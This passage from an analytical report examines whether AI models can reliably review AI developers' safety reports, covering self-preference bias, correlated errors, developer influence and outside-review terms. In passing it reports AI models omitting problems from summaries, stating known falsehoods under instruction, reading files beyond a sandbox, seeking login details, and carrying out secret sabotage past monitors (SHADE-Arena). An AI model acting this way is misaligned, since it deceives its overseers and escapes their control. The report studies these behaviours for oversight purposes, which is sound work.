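Some faults in safety reports resemble those in these benchmarks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme (secretly work against their developers) well enough to cause severe harm. The top-level claim was that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming, and its evidence applied only to particular versions of the model. The reviewers also found evidence attached to claims with no explanation of why it supported them. A model could look for all of these faults using only the report's text, and overstated claims are among the faults that models find most often in papers.

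Other faults can be found only with the internal record, and most benchmarks leave these out. Son and colleagues removed from SPOT any error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. This was reasonable, since a model given only the paper could not have found it. But a reviewing model is given access to Slack so that it can find faults of this kind.

The closest test is *SciCoQA* (2026), in which models compare a paper with its code and report discrepancies. In a detailed check of 20 papers, 88% of the discrepancies GPT-5 reported were real, and it found 51% of the real ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were about 94% and 41%. Newer models may do better, but checking a report against Slack messages may be harder than checking a paper against code, because people on Slack contradict each other and change their minds.

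An internal record makes some omissions much easier to find. Litvak's systems had to infer what a paper should have contained, whereas Mythos 5 could compare the Opus 5 draft with internal reports about subagents. But models can miss omissions even with the source material in front of them. On AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark that Litvak cites, they did badly at identifying deleted passages when given both the original and the edited text. Reviewing a safety report is harder than comparing two versions of a text, because the reviewer has to work out which of thousands of Slack messages should have affected the draft.

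The faults in a developer's report may also tend to make its model look safe, because the developer has an interest in that conclusion. Researchers who plant errors in papers have no such interest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that motivated reasoning could lead developers to choose tests that are less likely to bring out a dangerous capability. A report on such tests might contain no contradictions or miscalculations, and a reviewer who looked only for the kinds of error in these benchmarks would find nothing wrong.

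### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose that there is a probability *p* that a report has a material flaw. Let *r* be the chance that the reviewer objects if there is such a flaw, and *f* the chance that it objects if the report is sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after a clean verdict is:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* = 30%, *r* = 50% and *f* = 10%. Out of 100 reports, 30 are flawed and 70 are sound. The reviewer passes 15 of the flawed ones and 63 of the sound ones, so 15 of the 78 reports with a clean verdict are flawed, or about 19%. If the reviewer finds 90% of flaws instead of 50%, it passes only 3 flawed reports, and the share falls to about 4.5%.

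These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Anthropic's reviews. A recall of 50% is in line with several of the tests above, but those mostly count individual errors, whereas *r* applies to a whole report. If a report has three flaws and the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it will miss all of them only one time in eight. However, its misses are unlikely to be independent, since a model that overlooks one omission may overlook others for the same reason. It may also find a flaw but not consider it serious enough to mention. Anthropic could estimate these rates by planting faults in drafts.

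In the example with 50% recall, an objection changes the probability of a flaw more than a clean verdict does. The reviewer objects to 15 flawed reports and 7 sound ones, so an objection raises the probability from 30% to about 68%. If the false alarm rate were 30% instead of 10%, an objection would raise the probability only to about 42%, and a clean verdict would lower it to about 23%.

The value of a clean verdict also depends on the kind of flaw a reader is worried about. If the reviewer catches 90% of contradictions between the summary and the details, its approval is good evidence that there are none. If it catches only a fifth of omissions, the same share of reporting deficiencies that the human referees caught, a clean verdict lowers a 30% chance of a material omission to about 28%. If it objects to flawed and sound reports equally often, the chance stays at 30%.

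## Can a model fairly judge a report on its own family, and would another developer's model do better?

Even a skilled reviewer can fail to object to a flawed report. It may go easy on a related model, share that model's mistakes, or give the company that wrote the report the answer it seems to want. Anthropic has directly measured only the first of these problems, by testing whether Claude models give higher marks to work they believe another Claude model produced.

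### Does Claude mark Claude more gently?

Anthropic relies on Claude models to score its behavioral audits. The Mythos Preview card warns that a judge could collude with the model it is assessing, deliberately or by accident, if it recognises that model as itself or as another Claude model with similar habits.

Anthropic tests models for self-preference, the tendency to favour text said to come from oneself or one's family. A small Claude model produces transcripts of an agent at work, and in some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The model under test then scores how safely the agent behaved, from 0 to 10. The prompt sometimes attributes the transcript to Claude and sometimes to another developer's model. The difference between the average scores under the two labels measures self-preference.

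Anthropic runs the test in four variants. It changes whether the instructions tell the grader that it is Claude, and whether the grader can reason before giving a score. These are the results Anthropic has described in its 2026 cards:

| Grader | Extra points for transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when told that it is Claude |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
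| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1, not significant |
| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4, small but significant |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant |
| Mythos 5 | None significant |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.1, described as a clear bias |

The contents page of Anthropic's Opus 5 card lists no self-preference test. The result for Mythos 5.1 should also apply to Fable 5.1, which has the same weights.

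These results are fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the two models that wrote the published reviews, since neither showed a significant bias. If Anthropic makes Mythos 5.1 its next reviewer, that reviewer will have a known preference for Claude, though a very small one of 0.1 points out of 10.

A small average difference can hide a larger problem. The average would be the same if Mythos 5.1 added a tenth of a point to every transcript, which would hardly matter, or a full point to one in ten. If those were the transcripts with the worst behaviour, researchers might not look at them. The difference also doesn't show which label produces the right score, because a grader could be too lenient on Claude or too harsh on other models.

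A judge with this bias should favour two Claude models about equally, so the bias matters more when the judge compares a Claude model with a competitor's and favours only one of them. It could distort claims like Anthropic's that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models.

### From a transcript to a report

The test is a less direct guide to how a model reviews a report. Anthropic uses transcripts from a model that is not among the graders, so no grader can recognise its own work. This isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't test the other danger Anthropic described, that a judge recognises a related model by its habits. A reviewing model reads quotations from the assessed model's reasoning, and it might find them familiar or sensible because the two models share habits.

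Reviewing a report also requires a different judgment from the one in the test. The test's grader sees an agent break a rule and scores it, while a reviewer decides whether an account by Anthropic's staff is fair. A model could be strict about Claude's behaviour and still trust Anthropic too much. The audit scores "self-serving bias", which includes favouring the developer, but Anthropic doesn't discuss the result for Mythos 5.1, and acting out a scenario differs from reviewing a document.

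The closest thing to a test on a real report happened by accident, when Mythos Preview mistook the Mythos 5 assessment for one about itself. Anthropic found the resulting review slightly too warm. We would expect this if models judge text about themselves more leniently, but the transcript test had found almost no such tendency in Mythos Preview. There is also no comparison review in which Mythos Preview read the same draft without making that mistake. Anthropic could settle the question fairly easily by giving a model several copies of one draft that differ only in the name of the assessed model.

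### Models that make the same mistakes

A reviewer with no favouritism can still approve a bad argument because it would have made the same argument. Two models have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong about the same things, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a test of how well Opus 4.8 follows its constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Opus 4.7 graded about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 dimensions, and Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all of them. Anthropic warned that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. However, it did not think the grader's biases explained much of the result, and it referred readers to the self-preference test.

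That test doesn't fully answer the concern. Opus 4.7, the grader, had shown more self-preference than Opus 4.8. More importantly, changing the label on a transcript can't show whether two models reason alike. A preference for Claude would have helped every model in the comparison, since all were Claude models. But the advantage from reasoning like the grader would have been greatest for whichever model was most like Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 is its direct successor.

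Related models can also share a habit and so fail to see it as a fault. After Fable 5.1 used an outside compiler to read files beyond its sandbox, the testing partner searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, then reviewed Anthropic's section describing the incident as low in severity.

Mythos 5 was not especially lenient here, since it criticised the card for separating the incident from two similar observations. But it did not dispute the low severity rating in its published review, and readers can't tell whether that was because the rating was right or because the behaviour seemed normal to it.

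Some shared misses may happen because the reviewing model had too little computing time or poor instructions, which switching to a model from another family would not fix. Before training Mythos 5.1 on its computer-use tasks, Anthropic used older Claude models to search them for loopholes. The older models missed many, and a later audit found that about half the computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can catch more of these loopholes if they get much more computing time and better instructions.

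### Do different developers' models err alike?

Models from different developers also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

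The researchers found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, which supports using another developer's model as the reviewer. But they also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, and a developer looking for a capable outside reviewer would be choosing from these models.

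Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would lead us to expect. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The overlap also tended to grow as models became more capable.

Both studies mostly used questions with known answers, and neither tested reviews of safety reports. The tests with planted errors in scientific papers are closer to the task, but their results are mixed. If GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Reviewer3 had missed errors independently of one another in Litvak's test, we would expect the three to find about 90 of the 100 errors between them. All the systems together found 93, so there is no sign here that they mostly missed the same errors.

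However, the few errors they all missed were omissions, so two reviewers' misses can be fairly independent on average even when both reviewers tend to miss the same kind of error.

In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the six models' combined recall was 83.3%, about the same as the share of sampled errors that people judged valid (33 of 40). The models may therefore have missed few real errors, so the errors that all six missed may not be evidence of another shared blind spot.

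### The developer's hand in the verdict

Anthropic trains the reviewing model, selects it, writes the request and decides whether to publish the answer. It could influence the verdict at any of these stages, even unintentionally. For example, the request begins with a statement that staff would like the draft to be a broadly accurate summary, which could lead a sycophantic model to give a favorable verdict.

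Anthropic has tested how often its models give in when a user asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer, sometimes with pressure to accept it. Mythos Preview still reached the right answer more often than Anthropic's Opus models, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found it the most likely of the models it compared to reject questions based on things that don't exist. These results suggest that one hopeful sentence in a prompt would not sway Mythos Preview much. But a model has more room to be agreeable when asked if a report is "candid" than when asked a question with a right answer.

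The newest model, Mythos 5.1, did less well in a related test of how often a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anthropic found it less honest than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When its instructions called for it, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked, while noting in its reasoning that this was false but low in harm. A slightly too generous review might also seem low in harm. Anthropic has not yet published a review by Mythos 5.1, but it would need to consider this result before using the model for one.

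Control over publication could matter more than the wording of the request. In the earlier example, the reviewer objects to half of the flawed reports and 10% of the sound ones, and a clean verdict lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 19%. Now suppose that the developer runs the review three times and publishes the most favourable one. If the three runs are independent, a flawed report will get at least one clean verdict with a probability of

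1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

A sound report will get a clean verdict 99.9% of the time. Out of 100 reports, about 26 flawed ones and 70 sound ones will then get that verdict, so a report that gets it still has about a 27% chance of being flawed. Readers would learn almost nothing from the published review, even though it would look the same as in the first case.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has chosen among several reviews to get a favorable one. It disclosed the one discarded attempt we know of, for Opus 4.8, and gave a good reason for running the review again. It has also published substantial criticism that it could have left out, including Mythos 5's reservations about the 5.1 card, which Anthropic printed with its own explanation of each omission. Still, readers have to trust Anthropic on this, because nothing in the published process would prevent it from choosing among several reviews.

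### Who checked the reviewer?

Readers trust a reviewing model partly because its own alignment assessment went well. But the same company produced that assessment with much the same methods, so the reasoning is circular. If those methods have a weakness, both the reviewer and the assessed model may have passed because of it.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reviewed the alignment assessment of Mythos 5, which then reviewed those of Opus 5 and the 5.1 models. Confidence in Mythos 5 as a reviewer therefore depends partly on Mythos Preview's review, but the contents page of the Mythos Preview card lists no AI review of that model's own alignment assessment.

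The faults that matter most in a reviewer are those that would spoil a review. A model that hides bad news is unlikely to be a good reviewer, though one that guesses passwords may still be. Anthropic tests for hiding bad news by showing a model an unfinished coding task, apparently its own, and asking for a summary. The work has problems that the user probably hasn't noticed, such as failing tests or missing features. In some versions, the user also says the model seems to have done a great job.

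Mythos Preview failed to mention the important problems in 27.6% of these summaries, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, the model whose assessment it was reviewing. (The rate fell by a factor of more than seven, though Anthropic calls it a fivefold drop.) Writing these summaries somewhat resembles writing a short public verdict, since in both the model has to decide how much bad news to include. But the review prompt asks directly about misrepresentations and omissions, while the coding prompt never asks about problems, so Mythos Preview would probably do better on the review.

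Mythos 5 has a different weakness, motivated reasoning. Anthropic added a score for this to its audit after its models broke into real systems, and defines it as a model skewing its reading of evidence "toward a conclusion it has a stake in". Anthropic found more of it in Mythos 5 than in the two models whose assessments Mythos 5 reviewed, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, which were at about the same level.

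It isn't clear what stake Mythos 5 would have in a report on a different model. It may have had more reason to skew the evidence when it was trying to finish a hacking exercise than when it was comparing a draft with Slack messages. The result is still a reason for another check on its conclusions, especially favourable ones.

A more extreme possibility is that the reviewer deliberately hides what it knows to protect a related model. Anthropic has some indirect evidence on how well Mythos 5 could do this. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model monitors it for suspicious behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried the secret task in nearly every run, but a monitor that could read its reasoning caught it almost every time. When the monitor saw only what a user would see, Mythos 5 succeeded without raising suspicion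 in 14.4% of runs.

Anthropic instructed the model to carry out the secret task, so this shows an ability to deceive rather than a wish to. It also shows that concealment would be much harder if people could read the reviewer's reasoning, but readers of the system cards see only the final paragraph.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The obvious alternative is to bring in a model from another company, but all the published reviews are of the developer's own reports.

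In the best-known exchange between developers, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards to make the tests possible. Each company published its results that August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

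Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's. They were worse at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards and refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors.

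In this exercise, the companies tested each other's models, but neither reviewed the other's safety report or compared a draft with the other's internal discussions. OpenAI could learn how Claude behaved in OpenAI's tests, but not whether Anthropic's staff had worries that they left out of a system card.

The exercise weakens one objection to using a rival, that competitors would never cooperate or would publish only results that made the other side look bad. Anthropic praised a competitor's model, and both companies agreed to publish. But they had arranged the exchange in advance, and each was the subject of the other's report. Companies in that position may be polite to each other for fear of harsh treatment in return.

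Anthropic has since made limited use of other developers' models in its own assessments. Judge models from three developers scored Opus 4.8 in the Petri tests. That helps with self-preference when models score transcripts, but none of those judges evaluated the finished assessment.

### What a rival's model could and could not see

A rival's model has no reason to protect Claude, and because Anthropic did not train it, it may notice behavior that seems normal to every Claude model. Anthropic found that all its production models tried to obtain login details in every run of one test, so any reviewer from that group would share the habit. Another developer's model might have the same habit.

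The main difficulty with using another developer's model is access. Anthropic's reviews are valuable largely because the reviewer sees the internal record. A rival's model normally runs on the rival's computers, so Anthropic would have to send a competitor its staff's discussions of training methods, unreleased models and security problems. Some of the material also isn't Anthropic's alone to share. Anthropic needed permission from outside testers even to describe two of their observations in the 5.1 card.

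Anthropic could show another developer's model only the draft report. That model could check whether the summary matches the details and whether the tests support the conclusions. Both checks are useful, and the published review of Opus 4.8 did little of the second. But without the internal record, the outside model could not check whether the report is candid.

Another option is to use another company's open-weight model, which a developer can download and run on its own machines. Staff could then give the model the internal record without sending anything outside, though it may be a less capable reviewer. This would deal with family bias, but Anthropic would keep its other advantages, since it would still choose the model, write the request and control what it published.

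A developer that buys access to a rival's best public model may get answers from a different model. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers one of its safeguards, another Claude model can answer instead. Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 for this when the subject is cybersecurity, and Opus 5 when it is biology or AI research. In one security test, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1.

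That test consisted of attacks, so a safety report would probably trigger the safeguards much less often. But such reports describe hacking, sabotage and ways around monitoring. If OpenAI asked Fable 5.1 to review one of its drafts, part of the review could come from a weaker model. Someone would have to record which model read each section.

A competitor may also be too harsh, and its model could inherit a preference for its own side. Anthropic's self-preference test would reveal such a bias in a Claude reviewer, but someone would need to run an equivalent test on the rival's model. An unfair objection takes up staff time, and readers may not be able to tell that it is wrong. It is still easier to correct than an undeserved clean verdict, because the developer has a strong incentive to answer it.

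### What a second clean verdict adds

When two reviewers both pass the same report, the second verdict adds less the more often they make the same mistakes.

In the running example, the first reviewer passes 15 flawed reports and 63 sound ones out of 100. If the second reviewer is equally good and errs independently, it will pass half of the flawed reports and 90% of the sound ones. That leaves 7.5 flawed and 56.7 sound reports, so the chance that a passed report is flawed falls from about 19% to about 12%. If the second reviewer always makes the same errors as the first, it will pass all 78 reports and the chance will stay at about 19%.

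Real pairs of reviewers will be somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance that one reviewer passes a report of a given kind, and let *c* be the correlation between the two verdicts on reports of that kind, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both pass it is:

*q*² + *c* *q*(1 − *q*)

Each reviewer's chance of passing a report, *q*, is 50% for flawed reports and 90% for sound ones. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.5, both reviewers pass 37.5% of flawed reports and 85.5% of sound ones. When both pass a report, the chance that it is flawed is about 16%.

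This lets us compare a relative that has read the internal record with an outsider that hasn't. Suppose the outsider errs independently and still objects to 10% of sound reports but, without the record, objects to only 20% of flawed ones. If the first reviewer and this outsider both approve a report, the chance that it is flawed is about 17%. In this example, the outsider's independence doesn't quite make up for not having the record. With the record, its approval would lower the chance to 12%.

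The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation between reviewers of safety reports. The result also depends on the type of flaw. Another developer's model may be at least as good as one from the same family at finding a contradiction within the text, since neither needs access to Slack to find it. But if a flaw is an omission that only the internal record could reveal, the other developer's model may object to flawed and sound reports equally often, and its approval would then be no evidence that a report is free of such omissions.

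A second reviewer is most informative when it disagrees with the first. In the example with two independent and equally good reviewers, the second objects to 7.5 of the flawed reports that the first passed and 6.3 of the sound ones. A report with one clean verdict and one objection therefore has about a 54% chance of being flawed, well above the initial 30%. About 18% of the reports that pass the first review draw an objection from the second. Two reviewers with identical errors would never disagree, so a developer using them would lose these warnings and might take the constant agreement as a good sign.

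## What do norms for independent review require, and does an AI review meet them?

Bringing in another company's model would not by itself make a review independent, because the developer could still control how the review was done and published. Arguments about outside review of AI companies are therefore mostly about the terms on which the reviewer works:

- Selection and pay: a reviewer who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be kind.
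- Access: a reviewer who sees only the published report can't tell what it leaves out.
- Time: a reviewer needs long enough to ask questions and get answers, and a verdict that arrives after the release can't affect it.
- Publication: a favourable review means less if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.
- Redaction: somebody has to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, and could remove embarrassing facts at the same time.

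Greater access tends to reduce reviewers' freedom to publish. A developer that shows outsiders its training methods will want them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which gives the developer a say in what they publish.

### What METR saw and what it could say

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since 2025. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment assessments and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR could question staff in a shared Slack channel and had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about tests of an early version of Opus 4. The work took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October.

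METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised this way may learn to keep its intentions out of the text instead of giving them up, which would make its written reasoning poor evidence of what it intends. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

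A reviewing model that compared the draft with staff discussions could easily have missed this, because the first answer seems to have been an honest mistake. METR found the problem by asking a question that made Anthropic look again. Nothing in the published AI reviews suggests that the reviewing model could ask staff questions and wait for answers before writing its verdict.

METR still had to take a lot on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but interviewed only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

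METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning, or recognise a test, without writing anything down. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's revisions to the report it first sent METR.

METR was more open about such changes in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which is about Opus 4.6. It reviewed both the version it received on 11 February and the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March, and listed every issue it had dropped in between: two significant issues, six minor ones and one already settled in private correspondence.

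METR's verdicts on two related claims about Opus 4.6 show what an outside reviewer can add. METR agreed that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, partly because the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios and partly because the assessment had missed some milder misbehaviour. Anthropic's reviewing models can also check the first claim, which is about whether Anthropic reported its findings candidly, but how much reassurance that claim offers depends on whether the second is true.

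Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during this review. It told METR that its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of covert sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

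METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

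According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. A more basic flaw was that the survey's lowest answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

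METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence in the report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR had also said in its sabotage review that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use.

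Evidence from public use exists only after a release. METR's agreement in spring therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough evidence when it had to decide in February.

METR (2026) published two versions of this review on 8 May, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the first to readers. A reviewing model with access to the messages between Anthropic and the five employees could also have found the miscounted answer. But Anthropic's AI reviews have covered only the alignment sections of system cards, and this survey was about capabilities.

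Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews but did not, and the only change METR made for confidentiality was to reword one minor issue. METR hopes future checks before publication will be limited to redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. But nobody announces an AI review in advance, so readers might never learn that Anthropic had discarded one.

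In all these cases METR was judging an argument that Anthropic had written, using evidence that Anthropic had mostly selected. METR has also made its own case about risk in its *Progress Report* (2026), based on a study for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An AI review of a draft can't replace this kind of work, because the reviewing model starts from the developer's choice of what to discuss.

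### When Anthropic has to get an outside review

Anthropic sets out its terms for outside review in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3 took effect in February 2026. The details here are from version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since 8 July.

Reviewers need to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has also had to approve the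 choice of reviewer.

Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and removes material from the reviewer's copy only for legal reasons. In July it clarified that it can divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part is seen by at least one of them. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. A general veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's 2026 reviews would not fit these terms.

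The policy also asks reviewers whether they agree with the stated reasons for redactions in the public version, and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the report. Anthropic also asked internal and external reviewers of its April report on Mythos Preview whether the redactions were appropriate. In the system card reviews, the reviewing model has to apply Anthropic's restrictions to its own verdict.

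Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Since April, the Trust can also request a review of any risk report.

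Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, so METR's review of the February report went beyond what the policy required. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but it could stop doing what it does voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Even when the requirement applies, it covers only risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The policy does not require outside review of system cards, so on the day a card is released, the AI review is the only published comparison of the assessment with the company's internal discussions.

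The policy does not mention using an AI model as an external reviewer. Claude could not meet the policy's conditions anyway, because Anthropic owns it, trains it and can replace it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

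Agreeing on the details was harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and did not want approval rights over whole reports.

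Commercial secrets can also be important evidence about risk. In 2025, the only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment of Opus 4 and 4.1 concerned how the models differed from earlier ones, including how much more computing power was used to train them. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep these details private. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared them with the reviewers, so readers at least knew what METR had relied on.

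Payment raises a separate problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

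A shared fund could loosen the financial tie. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into one, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help set up. An evaluator would then be less likely to lose income for criticising one company, though the industry as a whole would still be paying.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR employee-level access as well. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from people at security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but argued that six people could not audit a leading AI company. They would have to read internal reviews, incident reports and test results while designing their own evaluations, and they would not get through everything. This is a good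 reason to give outside evaluators AI tools, since models are especially good at reading at this scale.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November to evaluate its work. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because the evaluators get the access each evaluation needs rather than the general access an employee has.

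Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings.

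The rule about conversations matters when comparing outside reviews with AI reviews, because Anthropic's reviewing models mainly read staff discussions. An outside reviewer under Apollo's terms might learn from such a discussion that a draft played down a problem, but be unable to publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it. The reviewer could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm a point. A reviewing model that leaves something out of its verdict because of the prompt's limits does not have to tell readers about the omission.

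Outsiders also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A model with access to Slack has an advantage here because it doesn't need anyone to volunteer information. But frightened staff may also write less on Slack, which would leave the model less to find.

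### The White House accord, audit proposals and laws

Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules. A company's own model is not an external auditor. It is less clear whether a company could satisfy the accord by paying a small contractor to review the company's reports with another developer's model.

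Judging by its record of such reviews, Google's commitments to outside review are less developed than Anthropic's. Google gave METR access to internal models for a study of four companies, and outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme effectively, but neither committed Google to letting outsiders review future reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them.

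The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants more demanding audits and has proposed four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system within a fixed period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. At every level, a third party would use private information to verify the developer's claims. Anthropic's reviewing models have the private information but are not a third party.

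Public rules also focus on outside testing and audits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. They are exempt if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they searched early enough and found nobody suitable. An AI review of a draft would not count as such an evaluation, whoever ran it, because the reviewing model does not test the assessed model. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

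Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As first introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Similar rules for AI reviews would have to make some person or organisation responsible for the model's verdict. At present, nobody outside Anthropic would face consequences if Mythos 5 approved a misleading assessment.

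### Three kinds of review compared

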